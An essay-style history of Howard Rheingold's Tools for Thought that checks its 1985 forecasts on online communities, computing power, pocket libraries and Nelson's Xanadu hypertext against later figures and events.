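# Howard Rheingold's Tools for Thought: the 2000 edition and how its 1985 forecasts turned out

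## The 1985 book, the 2000 edition and what counts as a forecast

*Tools for Thought*, by the American writer Howard Rheingold, is a history of computing and a forecast of what computers would become by the end of the twentieth century. Simon & Schuster published it in 1985. It traces the idea that a computer could help a person think, from Charles Babbage's calculating engines in Victorian London to the California laboratories of the early 1980s. MIT Press reissued the book in April 2000, when most of the dates Rheingold had set in his forecasts had passed. For a new afterword, he interviewed five of the people in the book again and looked back at the forecasts.

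Rheingold, born in 1947, is best known for *The Virtual Community* (1993), which is about social life online. It drew on his years as an early member of The WELL, an online community started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1985. He was the first executive editor of the web magazine HotWired and founded the web company Electric Minds in 1996. According to his site, *Howard Rheingold*, he also taught for long periods at Stanford and Berkeley.

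### The argument and the people in it

In his preface to the web edition of *Tools For Thought*, Rheingold argues that personal computing came from a few researchers who wanted to extend human thought and who spent years as heretics in their own profession. He thought the reporters who descended on Silicon Valley in the early 1980s were missing this better story. He grants that their tales of teenagers in garages were good stories, but denies that Steve Jobs simply thought up personal computing. Most computer people of 1950 saw the computer as a fragile, expensive device for mathematical calculation. The heretics suspected that a more interactive computer could help people build models, weigh alternatives and find patterns in information, and that it might even become a way for people to communicate. Rheingold calls such a machine a mind amplifier, meaning a computer that extends a person's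 thinking without replacing it.

Rheingold includes the history partly to support his forecast. Rheingold (1985) observes in the first chapter that mass production of sophisticated electronics can lag research prototypes by ten years or more. If that is right, someone could learn about the homes and schools of the mid-1990s by visiting the right laboratory in 1983, which is roughly what he did. The method is sensible, but it depends heavily on choosing the right laboratory and people.

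Rheingold sorts the people into three groups. The patriarchs laid the foundations of computing: Babbage, Ada Lovelace, George Boole, Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. He describes the patriarchs as dead, but he also writes of Shannon as alive, with neighbors who knew him for riding a motorcycle. The pioneers, all still at work in 1985, tried to turn the calculating machine into a tool that everyone could use. The infonauts are the youngest group, mostly in their twenties and thirties, though Ted Nelson, already a graduate student in 1960, was at least as old as the pioneer Alan Kay. Seven of these people matter most for the forecasts.

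| Person | Group | Work that Rheingold describes | Interview in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.C.R. Licklider | Pioneer | MIT psychologist who ran a Pentagon research office and funded time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively | No; he had died |
| Doug Engelbart | Pioneer | Led the group that built NLS, a 1960s interactive system with links and shared editing, meant to augment human intellect | Yes |
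| Robert Taylor | Pioneer | Took over Licklider's old office at 33 and became a "people collector", later at Xerox | Yes |
| Alan Kay | Pioneer | Conceived the Dynabook, a book-sized computer on which children could read, write and program | Yes |
| Brenda Laurel | Infonaut | Artist who wanted to build simulated worlds for play and learning | Yes |
| Avron Barr | Infonaut | Worked on expert systems, programs that give specialist advice using rules from human experts; the trade called this knowledge engineering | Yes |
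| Ted Nelson | Infonaut | Planned Xanadu, a worldwide publishing system for hypertext, meaning text with links that let a reader jump from one document or passage to another | No |

Jorge Arango, who owns the 2000 edition, finds the choice of patriarchs and pioneers spot-on in his review *Tools for Thought* (2021), but calls the choice of infonauts "more questionable". This is unsurprising, because the patriarchs were already established as important figures, while Rheingold had to pick the infonauts himself before they had finished their main work.

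### Two publishers

The fullest account of how the book came about is Castellani, Rheingold and Hafner's *Howard Rheingold*, an October 2000 interview on The WELL in which the journalist Katie Hafner asked most of the questions. Rheingold recalled that around 1982 he read Kay's 1977 *Scientific American* article about the Dynabook. He decided that Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Kay had worked in 1977, had to be about the coolest place on earth, and he began phoning its public relations department to beg for a job. The department had no job for him, but one weekend it urgently needed a speech about impact printers, and Rheingold wrote it.

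Other jobs followed, including helping two engineers draft a paper on network protocols, which he compared to writing in Greek. The work bored him, but it gave him access to the Alto, PARC's research computer, which had a mouse and a large screen. He used to drive forty minutes each way to write on it instead of on his own machine. He could also roam the building looking for stories, which was how he found Taylor. Taylor's papers led him to Engelbart, and he then went further back, to Boole, Babbage and others, to see how they fitted in. Much later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 61*, he said he stopped thinking of computers as better typewriters when he met Engelbart.

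So the book's cast partly reflects whom Rheingold could reach from PARC. His view of networks was similarly limited, because he had no account on the ARPAnet, the Pentagon's research network and a forerunner of the internet. His firsthand knowledge of life online came from The Source, one of the commercial dial-up services then called information utilities (CompuServe was another), and from bulletin board systems (BBSs), small computers on a telephone line where callers left and read messages.

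Simon & Schuster had planned the book for the fall of 1984, but its computer-book division postponed it until spring 1985 to get a book about the Apple IIc out in time. On the day of publication, the company dissolved the division. A sales representative told Rheingold that the order forms had gone out without his title on them. *The New York Times* asked for his photograph, which he took as a sure sign of a review. He bought the paper every day for a month, but no review appeared. "Book sank like a stone," he told Castellani and colleagues. Rheingold is the only witness to most of this, and he tells it as a funny story, but he had given Richards the same outline a year earlier in *FM Interviews* (1999). He also told Richards that the publisher laid off forty people the day the book came out.

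The book went out of print and the rights reverted to Rheingold. In 1995 he began putting the chapters on the web, a few weeks apart, with a short comment on each in his site's log, *What's Happening* (1996). MIT Press sent him a manuscript to evaluate and paid him in books. He emailed to ask whether it would reissue his old titles, and an acquisitions editor, Jeremy Grainger, took up the idea. Rheingold negotiated the contract himself because the sums were too small to interest his agent. MIT Press also reissued *The Virtual Community* under the same arrangement.

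The subtitle changed from "The People and Ideas of the Next Computer Revolution", as given on Rheingold's web copy of the 1985 *Tools For Thought*, to "The History and Future of Mind-Expanding Technology" in the MIT Press edition. Penguin's listing for *Tools for Thought* (2000) dates that edition to 13 April 2000. In 1985 the revolution was still to come, and Rheingold called his first chapter "The Computer Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". By 2000, a good part of the future the book described had already happened.

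### The afterword

Rheingold calls the addition "the new chapter", and MIT Press calls it an afterword. For it, he interviewed Taylor, Engelbart, Kay, Laurel and Barr again in 1999. Nelson was the only living person among the seven above whom he did not interview again, even though the book's last chapter takes its title from Nelson's Xanadu.

Rheingold told Castellani and colleagues that the purpose was to go through his own forecasts and those of the experts "to see where we were right and where we were wrong". He called this "retrospective futurism". He has used the phrase loosely, since in the web preface it describes the 1985 book itself, but the later sense of reviewing how one once imagined the future is the useful one.

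The afterword does not seem to be available online. The free copies of the book end before it, but they are easy to mistake for the new edition because Rheingold put a notice of the MIT Press reissue at the top of his web text, and other sites copied the notice along with the chapters. One PDF that circulates with the date 2000 contains chapters 1 to 14 and the footnotes, and ends with a 1985 copyright line. Without the printed book, the afterword is known only through secondhand reports, which vary considerably in reliability.

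Arango, who had read the afterword, writes that Rheingold brings the story up to the late 1990s, remarks that prediction is hard, and shows how far the work of the people he talked to had or had not advanced in the meantime. Arango also mentions predictions of what might come next, but describes all of this only in general terms and quotes nothing from the afterword.

Rheingold's comments on The WELL are more specific, but most of them are not about the afterword. He does say that the afterword contains Barr's explanation of why expert systems never spread as expected. The other opinions he gave Hafner, on schools for example, date from October 2000. They may well match what he had written for MIT Press some months before, but it would be wrong to quote them as if they came from the book.

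MIT Press's blurb calls Rheingold's attempt to envision the 1990s "remarkably prescient". The same wording appears in Penguin's listing and in an MIT Press mailing that Tripathi, in *14.0173 new book* (2000), forwarded to an email list for humanities scholars, so both repeat a single opinion, that of a company selling the book. Rheingold was more reserved. In his log for February 1996 he wrote that the book "ages well, for the most part", then immediately discussed a chapter that had turned out wrong.

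### How to judge the forecasts

The last chapter of *Tools for Thought* contains many predictions by people other than Rheingold. Nelson promised that his hypertext worlds were "possible soon", and Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, two early students of computer conferencing, expected it to spread far beyond laboratories and think tanks. Rheingold reports these predictions with sympathy and sometimes with skepticism, allowing that Nelson might turn out to be a prophet or a crackpot. If one of them failed, the fault lies mainly with the person who made it, though Rheingold did choose whom to listen to. Rheingold's own forecasts are the ones he makes in his own voice, such as that the online population will inevitably grow from tens of thousands to millions.

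A few passages mix Rheingold's own forecasts with other people's. In the first chapter he writes that if the predictions of "some of the people in this book" stay accurate, the whole environment will take on a kind of intelligence by the turn of the century. The next two sentences, about the chip in a telephone receiver and the written knowledge in a schoolchild's pocket, have no such condition and name nobody, so it seems fair to count them as Rheingold's and the first as borrowed.

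Rheingold later gave the book's horizon as the mid-1990s in the web preface, 1995 in the 1996 log, and "toward the end of the millennium" on The WELL. The book is often more exact. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would join together in new kinds of communities before "today's first-graders" left high school, and a child in first grade in the spring of 1985 would normally have graduated in 1996. He expected the telephone chip "fifteen years from now", which means 2000. Where the book gives a date, the forecast should be judged by that date, with a year's leeway because he wrote some of the book in 1983 and 1984. Where it gives no date, or only a "soon", the end of the century is a reasonable limit because he repeatedly says he is writing about the years up to then. Under that limit, a forecast that came true in 2010 counts as a good idea with the wrong date.

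The remaining questions for each forecast are whether it came true, when, and in what form. The last is awkward to answer, as Rheingold foresaw. He compares the online experiments of his day to old films of early flying machines, which make modern audiences laugh, although one of those ridiculous spiral-winged contraptions came very close to the principle of the helicopter. A forecast can be right about the principle but wrong about the machine, the business or the people who would build it, and a plain yes or no hides that. Some forecasts have the opposite problem of being too vague to fail. Rheingold had "little doubt", for example, that the new machines would change how people think, learn and communicate. He gave no date or measure, so it is hard to imagine what evidence would have proved him wrong, and he should not get much credit for being right.

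Rheingold also hedged his forecasts. In chapter 1 he calls the chance of accurately predicting the social impact of any new technology "questionable, to say the least". In the last chapter he warns that the unexpected happens as soon as something looks like a good model for the future, and that "we should get used to expecting the unexpected". These warnings deserve some weight where he is guessing what people would do with computers or whether it would be good for them, but they are a much weaker excuse for the several claims in which he gave a number and a date.

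## Networked computers and online communities: the forecasts checked against figures

Rheingold's boldest forecast about networks comes in the book's second paragraph, where he expects "hundreds of millions of people" to form new kinds of communities before the first-graders of the time finish high school. Counting from spring 1985, the deadline is 1996. But Rheingold also remarks in the same chapter that the college class of 1999 "is already on its way", which suggests 1995. Students who finished a four-year degree in 1999 left high school in 1995, and they were in first grade in 1983–84, when he was writing part of the book. So the deadline is 1995 or 1996, or 1997 at the latest with a year's leeway.

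### How many people were online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates the number of internet users each year. *Key Global Telecom Indicators for the World Telecommunication Service Sector* (US Census Bureau, 2008) reprints the ITU's counts for 1995 and for 1999 onward. For 1996 to 1998, *Internet users for the World*, a World Bank series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, gives the share of the world's population using the internet. Multiplying that share by the world's population gives a rough count. The latest estimate comes from ITU (2026).

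| Year | Internet users | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 2.6 million | 0.05% |
| 1995 | 40 million | 0.7% |
| 1996 | about 77 million | 1.3% |
| 1997 | about 120 million | 2.0% |
| 1998 | about 190 million | 3.1% |
| 1999 | 277 million | 4.6% |
| 2000 | 399 million | about 6.5% |
| 2026 | 6.3 billion | 76% |

If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, the world reached that number in 1999, three or four years later than forecast. Estimates made at the time were lower but also point to 1999. ITU (2001) put the total for 2000 at 315 million, including some 80 million newcomers that year, which implies about 235 million in 1999.

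Personal computers spread as soon as Rheingold forecast, but people connected them later than he expected. The Census Bureau's table lists 235 million personal computers worldwide in 1995, nearly six for every internet user.

People can also be online without belonging to a community. Our World in Data's *Number of people using the Internet* counts anyone who went online in the last three months, so a person who only looked up a train time in 1999 is included. ITU reported that Yahoo's sites, the most popular on the web, had about 90 million visitors in November 2000, and that the average user spent almost an hour a month on them. Yahoo had clubs and chat rooms, but an hour a month leaves little time for taking part in a community.

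Nobody seems to have counted online community members properly. In *The Virtual Community, second edition* (Solomon and Rheingold, 2000), a discussion on The WELL, Rheingold guessed in passing that there were "hundreds of thousands of online social networks". If he meant 300,000, they would have needed an average of nearly 700 members each to hold 200 million people, and more if people belonged to several, as many did. That is possible but seems high for discussion groups. The strict version of the forecast probably came true in the early 2000s, and by 2009 at the latest, when Facebook alone passed 200 million users.

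Taylor's forecast was more cautious and more accurate. In 1983 he told Rheingold that interactive communities might need another ten or twenty years of hard work before they truly affected the wider population. That range, 1993 to 2003, was about right. Still, Rheingold's error looks small beside what people in the telephone business believed. He told Solomon and other members of The WELL that the executives he interviewed in 1992 at the regional Bell companies, NTT, France Telecom and BT were either unaware of the internet or dismissive of it. He had expected online communication to spread far beyond enthusiasts by then, but he said the web's effect on culture and society went well beyond his expectations.

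### The Source, the bulletin boards and the price of an hour

The forecast in the last chapter is more modest. Rheingold calls the growth of the online population "from tens of thousands to millions" inevitable and is sure it will bring prices down. He gives no date, so the end of the century serves as the deadline.

Rheingold started with The Source, which opened in McLean, Virginia, in June 1979 and which *Reader's Digest* bought a year later. At the end of 1982 it had over 25,000 subscribers and was adding more than 1,000 a month, on a system with room for 250,000. At 1,000 a month, it would have taken until 2001 to fill up. Rheingold deserves some credit for expecting growth to speed up, since a forecast based on that rate would never have reached millions.

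Joining cost $100, and each hour of use cost $7 to $22. An hour every evening for a month therefore cost $210 to $660, when average income in the United States was roughly $1,400 a month. Partway through the first chapter of an electronic serial about a man frozen alive, Rheingold realized how much he was spending on connect time and gave up on it.

The forecast came true on both counts. The World Bank's figures imply over two million internet users by 1990, though most were at universities and research laboratories rather than in the home market Rheingold had in mind. CompuServe and its rival Prodigy each passed a million subscribers in the early 1990s. By early 2000, according to ITU (2000), the world's twenty largest internet providers had about 53.7 million subscribers in total.

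America Online (AOL) had moved to a flat fee of about $20 a month in 1996, and two of the twenty providers on the ITU's list, AltaVista and Freei, were free. The ITU estimates that in 2026 the median price of a basic mobile data plan worldwide is 1.2 percent of average income, but 6.1 percent in the least developed countries. Rheingold argued that more subscribers would make the service cheaper for each. That was probably part of the reason prices fell, but competition and cheaper modems must have helped too.

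Neither of the systems he described sustained the growth for long. CompuServe bought The Source in 1989 and closed it, and AOL took over CompuServe's own service in 1998. Bulletin boards did better than he expected for a while. He estimated that there were at least hundreds in 1984 and would probably soon be thousands, while trade estimates for the United States ten years later were around 60,000. Their users then left for the web within a few years. Many people could use a website at once without paying long-distance rates, whereas a typical board ran on one home computer with one telephone line, so it could take only one caller at a time, and anyone outside the local area paid long-distance rates.

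### What Rheingold found on the boards

Much of what Rheingold saw there is now ordinary. On a New Jersey board called Sunrise, he took the name Johnny Jupiter and joined a conversation made up entirely of lists of people's favorite people. The regulars had names like Tater Tot and Clock Speed. One night the board's operator asked to chat, and they typed messages to each other in real time. Weeks later he learned that the operator, Clyde Ghost Monster, was a sixteen-year-old girl who ran the board from her bedroom, and that she didn't know who had started the lists.

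Clyde sent Rheingold to a board in Santa Cruz where people could reply to any message or to any reply, as on most discussion sites now. People there had started a religion through a conference about starting one. He also found witches, Christians, meditators, software pirates, password-protected newsletters and dating boards. He noted that a few people on the sex boards were looking for partners to meet, but most wanted fantasy conversations with strangers.

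In 1984, The Source already had view counts and paid writers for readers' attention, with an audience of tens of thousands. Subscribers could publish there and earn a share of what readers paid for their time online. David Hughes, who called himself Sourcevoid Dave, taught classes by modem to students around the world and put out a magazine from his home in Colorado. Its menu listed each piece's length, how many times it had been read and when someone had last read it.

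Rheingold was reporting what he saw, so none of this is strictly a forecast. But he ended a book about the future with teenagers, pagans and a man with a newsletter, at a time when publicity about the boards was mainly about hackers. He thought the community had already changed so fast that piracy and destructive hacking were only a small part of it. He judged what people would want from networks better than he predicted when things would happen.

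### The hope of a defense against central control

Near the end of the book, Rheingold writes that cheap, powerful computers and "self-organizing distributed networks" give a population "a potentially powerful defense against any centrally organized technological tyranny".

The hope is based on how the ARPAnet worked. Many of its planners believed it would need a huge computer in the middle of the country to translate between incompatible machines. Wesley Clark, who had designed an early small computer, suggested putting a small computer at each site instead. Rheingold explains that these machines passed along packets of data, and each packet carried the information needed to route it, so nobody had to direct the traffic from the center.

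The internet kept that design, but the design only determines how messages travel. A company can still run the place where people meet on its own computers and set the rules there. Rheingold describes The Source as "essentially a centrally controlled time-sharing technology" and the boards as a wilder kind of network culture. He doesn't consider that the centrally controlled kind might become dominant, as it mostly has. Facebook, YouTube and WeChat each have more than a billion users, and each resembles The Source more than the boards because one company decides who may stay and what they see.

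Rheingold also noticed that a bulletin board's operator was a sort of benevolent dictator who could throw anyone off. Being thrown off mattered little when a caller could dial another number or set up a rival board with a home computer and a modem, but it matters much more when everyone a person knows is on the same service.

Signs of this had appeared by the time of the second edition. Of the eight smallest providers on the ITU's list for 2000, six belonged to telephone companies. One of the six was Wanadoo, which had 1.1 million subscribers and was owned by France Telecom, one of the companies where Rheingold had met unaware or dismissive executives in 1992. In January 2000, three months before MIT Press reissued the book, AOL agreed to buy Time Warner. That autumn Rheingold told Solomon and the others that it was too bad there was no business model to sustain "quality culture" on the web,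 where he had hoped a thousand flowers would bloom. Advertising later worked very well as a business model, but mostly for the platforms.

In fairness, he wrote "potentially". Anyone can still run a website or a mail server without asking Facebook, so the defense he described exists. Most people just don't use it. His mistake was to expect that a network without a center would lead to services without one, and the book gives no real argument for that step. (Whether online talk was good for democracy is a separate matter, and one on which Rheingold later changed his mind.)

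### The chip in the telephone

Rheingold's most precise forecast was that by 2000 a telephone receiver would contain a chip with "more computing power than all the technology the Defense Department can buy today".

A reasonable yardstick is the Cray X-MP, the leading American supercomputer of 1984. The largest model cost about $15 million and could do at most some 800 million arithmetic operations a second. A popular mobile phone of 2000, such as Nokia's 3310, had a main processor running at about 13 megahertz, plus a signal processor for speech. Even at a generous estimate of 100 million simple operations a second, the phone had an eighth of the Cray's speed. This comparison understates the gap, because the Cray worked with much longer numbers. Rheingold probably meant the telephone on the kitchen wall, which had even less computing power.

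A high-end phone of the mid-2020s can do around 2 trillion operations a second on its graphics processor, the same as 2,500 Crays. These are all peak ratings, which allow only rough comparisons, but the gaps are so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

This forecast is hard to score because the result depends on how the word "all" is read. If a phone only has to beat the best single machine the Pentagon could buy, the forecast came true around 2010. If it has to beat a hundred of them, which is closer to what the Pentagon could really have bought, it came true around 2013 or 2014. Taken literally, the claim is still false. The Defense Department was spending roughly $250 billion a year, enough for nearly 17,000 Crays with a combined speed of about 13 trillion operations a second, though nobody could have built that many. A current phone manages about a seventh of that speed. On every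 reading, the forecast had failed in 2000.

Rheingold could have predicted this from a figure in his own book. Taylor recalled that his team at PARC expected the Alto's main memory to cost $7,000 in 1974 and about $35 ten years later, a fall by a factor of 200. If the price of computing power fell at the same rate, a $15 million Cray would cost about $5,300 in 2000, as much as an expensive desktop computer, and that would buy only one Cray rather than all of them. The price would take nearly 24 years, until about 2009, to fall to $50, a plausible sum for a phone's main chip.

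Taylor was too optimistic about hardware as well. In 1984 he challenged Rheingold to come to his office in five years and see a desktop machine twice as fast as the biggest supercomputer of the day. Desktop machines did not reach that speed until about 1999, ten years later than he predicted. Rheingold's phone forecast was also about ten years early, even if "all" is read generously.

Rheingold was right, however, to pick the telephone. By 1999 the world had more mobile subscriptions (490 million) than personal computers (435 million), according to the Census Bureau's table, and the phone later became the computer that most people own.

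### The library in the schoolchild's pocket

The book's next sentence makes the most extravagant forecast of all, that "all the written knowledge in the world" would be among the things in "every schoolchild's pocket". It gives no date, but it directly follows the forecast about the telephone chip, so 2000 seems fair for this one too.

As a claim about storage, it was far from true in 2000 and is still false. The plain text of a book takes up about a megabyte, and Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. Their text would take up about 130 terabytes, not counting journals, newspapers or archives. A pocket organizer of 2000 with 8 megabytes of memory could hold eight books. A phone with a terabyte of storage, which is a lot even now, can hold a million, or less than 1 percent of the total. Compression would let it hold several times as many, but still not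 all of them.

A phone with a connection doesn't need to store the library, though, so the better test is how many children have one. There is no good worldwide figure for that. ITU estimates that 84 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone in 2026, but most of those people are adults and some of the phones have no internet access. Its estimate that 86 percent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet doesn't cover most schoolchildren, who are younger. The figures are still enough to rule out "every", because in low-income countries only 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own any kind of mobile phone and only 32 percent of the population is online. In high-income countries, where phone ownership is above 95 percent, the forecast is probably close to true for teenagers.

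ITU (2022) points out that access does not determine what young people gain from the internet, and that their digital skills affect both the opportunities and the risks. Rheingold had told his readers to forget about "computer literacy", because the need for it would disappear as machines grew more intelligent. Young people generally have better digital skills than adults, but the ITU was still calling for more training in 2026.

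Much of the world's written knowledge is under copyright, and readers must pay for a good deal of it. Google has scanned tens of millions of books, but it can show only short extracts, or nothing, from most of those still in copyright. A fourteen-year-old with a phone can therefore search the text of a book but may not be allowed to read it. Rheingold's sentence leaves out this problem, although his last chapter describes Nelson's proposed solution, which was to pay authors a small royalty whenever someone called up their work.

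## Hypertext: the designs in the book compared with the web

Nelson's royalty was one part of Xanadu, which grew out of a student project. At Harvard in the fall of 1960, Nelson had more notes than he could manage, and for a programming course he began writing software to store his manuscripts, let him rework them and print the result. After about 40,000 lines, he realized he had badly underestimated the job. "I mistook a clear view for a short distance," Rheingold quotes him as admitting twenty-three years later.

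### What Nelson wanted to build

Nelson wanted the computer to keep every earlier version of a text, so that a writer could go back to it. It would also show which passages two versions shared and where they differed. Rheingold points out that this had uses well outside literature. Lawyers put contracts together from standard paragraphs, and Boeing's computers held 47 versions of the design for the 747. Nelson estimated that this kind of work took up about 5 percent of gross national product, though Rheingold doesn't say how Nelson got the figure.

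Links came next. A reader would point at a mark in the text to bring up the cited material, and a return button would lead back to the same spot. Engelbart's NLS had a very similar feature, and he thought he and Nelson had simply hit on the idea at about the same time. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Nelson (2011) lists the back button as his best-known design, dates it to 1966–67 and adds that he had to fight for it.

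Nelson added royalties to turn this into a publishing system. Anyone could publish a text on Xanadu, from a sonnet to a textbook, and quote any other document. The owner's royalty would depend largely on how long the reader spent with the document. Nelson planned no central catalog and expected users to write indexes, directories and guided tours on their own initiative and publish them like any other document.

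The chapter says little about how quotation would work. Wolf (1995) explains in *The Curse of Xanadu*, an article for *Wired*, that Nelson banned literal copying. A quotation would point to the original passage, which the system would fetch whenever somebody read the quotation. Nelson called this transclusion. Links would work in both directions, so a reader could find everything that pointed to a document. Anyone could also attach a link to somebody else's text.

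### One paper citing another

Rheingold's main example is scientific literature, because scientists cite each other constantly and were already publishing more than anyone could read. A new paper on sleep might quote a paragraph of results from a paper published ten years earlier.

In Xanadu, a reader who doubts the results points at the quotation, and the older paper opens at that paragraph. If its authors have corrected a number since then, the system still has the original wording and can show both versions with the change marked. Someone who starts from the older paper can follow the links the other way and find the new one, along with any paper that disputes the results. The payment divides too. At a royalty of 60 cents an hour, a reader who spent 18 minutes on the new text and 2 minutes on the quoted paragraph would pay 18 cents to the new paper's owner and 2 cents to the older one's.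 (The rate and the way of splitting it are only for illustration, as Rheingold gives neither.)

On the web, the new paper contains a copy of the paragraph and a link in its list of references. The link probably uses a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent number that the publisher is supposed to keep pointed at the older paper's current address. The link usually opens the top of the older paper, so the reader has to search for the passage. If the reader's university has no subscription, the publisher may charge about $40, and the authors normally get none of it. A correction often appears as a separate notice, while the copied paragraph keeps the uncorrected number. The reader can use Google Scholar or a similar index to find out who else has cited the older paper.

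Even so, the reader gets from one paper to the other in seconds. Rheingold imagined each footnote as a window or door into the cited document, and that part of the forecast came true, except where access to the document is restricted.

### What the web left out, and what came back

Mark Miller, one of Xanadu's lead programmers, told Wolf that "what the Web is doing is easy". A web link is just an address. If the owner of a page moves or deletes it, the web doesn't notify the people who linked to it, and their links stop working. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38 percent of the pages it had sampled from 2013 were gone ten years later. On English Wikipedia, 11 percent of the reference links were dead, and 54 percent of the articles had at least one dead reference link.

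Xanadu would have avoided this by keeping everything. But a reader of Wardrip-Fruin's *Wired and the vision thing* (2004), a blog post defending Nelson, objected that unbreakable links would require a system that stopped authors from deleting their old work. The objection is serious, because many people would rather lose some links than have everything they wrote at fifteen stay up forever. Rob Jellinghaus, the youngest of the Xanadu programmers, came to a similar view and told Wolf that "maybe forgetting is good".

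The web also has no built-in record of versions, and a publisher who changes a page usually overwrites the old one. Some services have added their own records. Wikipedia keeps the history of every article and lets anyone compare two versions, GitHub does the same for programmers, and the Internet Archive saves dated copies of other people's pages. Techdirt's *Interviewing Ted Nelson* (2001) suggested, nine months after Wikipedia opened, that wikis were a lot closer than the web to what Nelson had in mind. That is right about versions, but Wikipedia pays no royalties, and it can't preserve other people's pages, so some of its references are dead.

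Payment has a similar history. The web's technical standard includes a code for "Payment Required" but reserves it for future use. Payment for reading came back inside companies that could bill all their readers at once. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, for instance, has paid authors by the page read since 2015, which is close to Nelson's royalty on reading time and to what The Source was doing in 1984. A general system would have needed copyright owners to agree. Gwern Branwen, who runs a large hypertext website, argues in the essay *Project Xanadu* that they would have rejected Nelson's terms with horror, because anyone could have reused their work without asking.

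Nelson was half right about indexes. Rheingold's summary of the idea, that "order would become a valuable commodity", is one of the best forecasts in the chapter, as Google's profits show. Yahoo began in 1994 as a directory that people compiled by hand, much as Nelson expected. But as Wardrip-Fruin concedes, Nelson didn't foresee that statistical methods would easily beat such directories. Users still contributed unintentionally, because Google's original method ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it.

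Nelson also predicted scale well. Rosenberg (2004) quotes a pitch for Xanadu in which Nelson expected hundreds of thousands of servers, billions of documents and "hundreds of millions of simultaneous users". His estimate for servers was far too low. His estimate for documents was about right by 2000, when Google's index passed a billion pages. The web also reached his estimate for users, though somewhat later if "simultaneous" means online at the same moment.

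It is less clear that anyone needed transclusion. In December 2024, Branwen looked at a restored Xanadu demonstration, with lines running across the screen from the Book of Genesis to commentaries on it, and found it "completely unreadable". Branwen calls the idea a solution in search of a problem, because hardly any text other than scripture and literary criticism needs line-by-line commentary. Nelson didn't lay out his own books that way, although he pasted up *Computer Lib* by hand and could have chosen any layout.

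The criticism fits the demonstration better than the general idea. People often embed YouTube videos in their own pages, and on social media they quote each other's posts with the original attached. The material stays with its owner, as Nelson wanted. But people nearly always embed the whole item, whereas Xanadu's programmers put enormous effort into making it possible to address any stretch of text, down to a single character.

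The case for two-way links is stronger. Miller and his colleagues argued that a false claim does less harm if its refutation stays attached to it wherever it goes. The Community Notes that users add to misleading posts on X are a small version of this. But if anyone can add a link, so can spammers, and they ruined trackbacks, a system that notified blogs when somebody linked to them. Nelson's solution, according to Wardrip-Fruin, was to accept all links and let each reader choose whose to see, such as the author's or those of friends. That might have worked for readers, but someone would still have had to store the spam.

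### Gold mine or boondoggle

Rheingold did not predict whether Xanadu would succeed. In 1984, Nelson and his associate Roger Gregory had a long program in C, and Rheingold wrote that it would be either a gold mine for Nelson and a boon to humankind or "yet another crackpot boondoggle".

For a few years commercial success looked possible for Xanadu. In April 1988 Autodesk, a maker of design software, announced that it would acquire 80 percent of Xanadu. Autodesk's founder, John Walker, promised a product by 1989 that would begin to change the world by 1995. Nelson wanted a chain of franchises with snack bars where the public could use the system, and Ian Feldman wrote in the newsletter *TidBITS* that the first would open in Palo Alto in January 1993.

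Autodesk pulled out five months before that date. By Wolf's account, the programmers had thrown away Gregory's code, started again in another language and kept redesigning the new version. Then Autodesk's share price collapsed, and a new chief executive ended the funding. Gregory still believed the old code had been six months from completion, and Miller believed the same about the new code. Slow machines were part of the problem. A former Xanadu programmer said at the party Branwen attended that converting and compiling the program took about a week each time. The code came out in 1999, and a small working version followed on the web in 2014.

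Walker was right about the date. Hypertext was beginning to change the world by 1995, but it was Tim Berners-Lee's hypertext. Nelson's comment to Wolf on the web was "nice try". In *Netscape and Xanadu*, an undated video from his years in Japan, Nelson describes a plan to make micropayments and quotation work with Netscape, then the leading browser. He calls this constraint "the Netscape keyhole".

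Wolf's article is vivid and unkind. He calls Xanadu the longest-running case of vaporware (software that a company announces but never delivers) in the history of computing and, in the closing pages, a symptom of madness. Nelson replied in 1996 on the Cyberspace Report, a California radio show. The host, Jim Whitehead, recalled that Nelson had called the article almost libelous. "Not almost, definitely," Nelson answered, in an extract that a reader posted on the technology site OSnews. He said that Wolf had charmed his way into Nelson's confidence while hiding his bias, then made serious researchers look like blundering hobbyists. His best example was that Wolf writes that Gregory was no computer scientist, yet credits him and Miller with inventing a new addressing system based on advanced mathematics.

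That criticism was fair, and Wolf made at least one factual mistake. He describes Berners-Lee as "completely ignorant of the Xanadu propaganda", but Berners-Lee's 1989 proposal for what became the web credits Nelson with the word "hypertext". Still, Nelson's complaints were mostly about tone and credentials, and they don't change the fact that thirty years of work had produced nothing people could use. In a survey of Project Xanadu, Nelson complained that critics had never understood the group's technical work, but they could hardly have understood it while the programmers were bound to keep their central data structure secret.

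Wardrip-Fruin defends Nelson by arguing that NLS and the Dynabook never shipped either. That isn't true of NLS, which Engelbart's group used every day and which the company Tymshare later sold under another name. Wardrip-Fruin's better argument is that Nelson helped design the Hypertext Editing System at Brown University in the 1960s. That system worked, and NASA used it to produce documentation for the Apollo missions.

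Xanadu was a boondoggle as a business. Nelson was right that hypertext was "possible soon" and that it would make "lots of money", although the money went to other people.

### Kay's complaint: readers who don't write

In October 2000, Rheingold told Castellani and colleagues that Kay, in the afterword, had found the web "less symmetrical than he had hoped", because not every consumer of information was also an author.

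The first web browser, which Berners-Lee wrote in 1990 for the NeXT computer, was symmetrical. It was also an editor, so people could change a page or add a link in the same window where they read it. But few people owned a NeXT, and his colleagues found the editing hard to reproduce on other machines, so they left it out of the simpler browsers they wrote next. Mosaic, which made the web popular in 1993, was for reading. By the time Rheingold interviewed Kay in 1999, anyone who wanted to publish a page generally needed a second program or service and space on a server.

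Blogs, wikis and social media then removed most of those obstacles, and what followed suggests that the tools were only part of the problem. About a quarter of a million people edit Wikipedia in a typical month, while readers reach it from more than a billion devices. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets by American adults. Far more people publish something now than in 1999, especially if comments and holiday photographs count, but Kay's description still holds.

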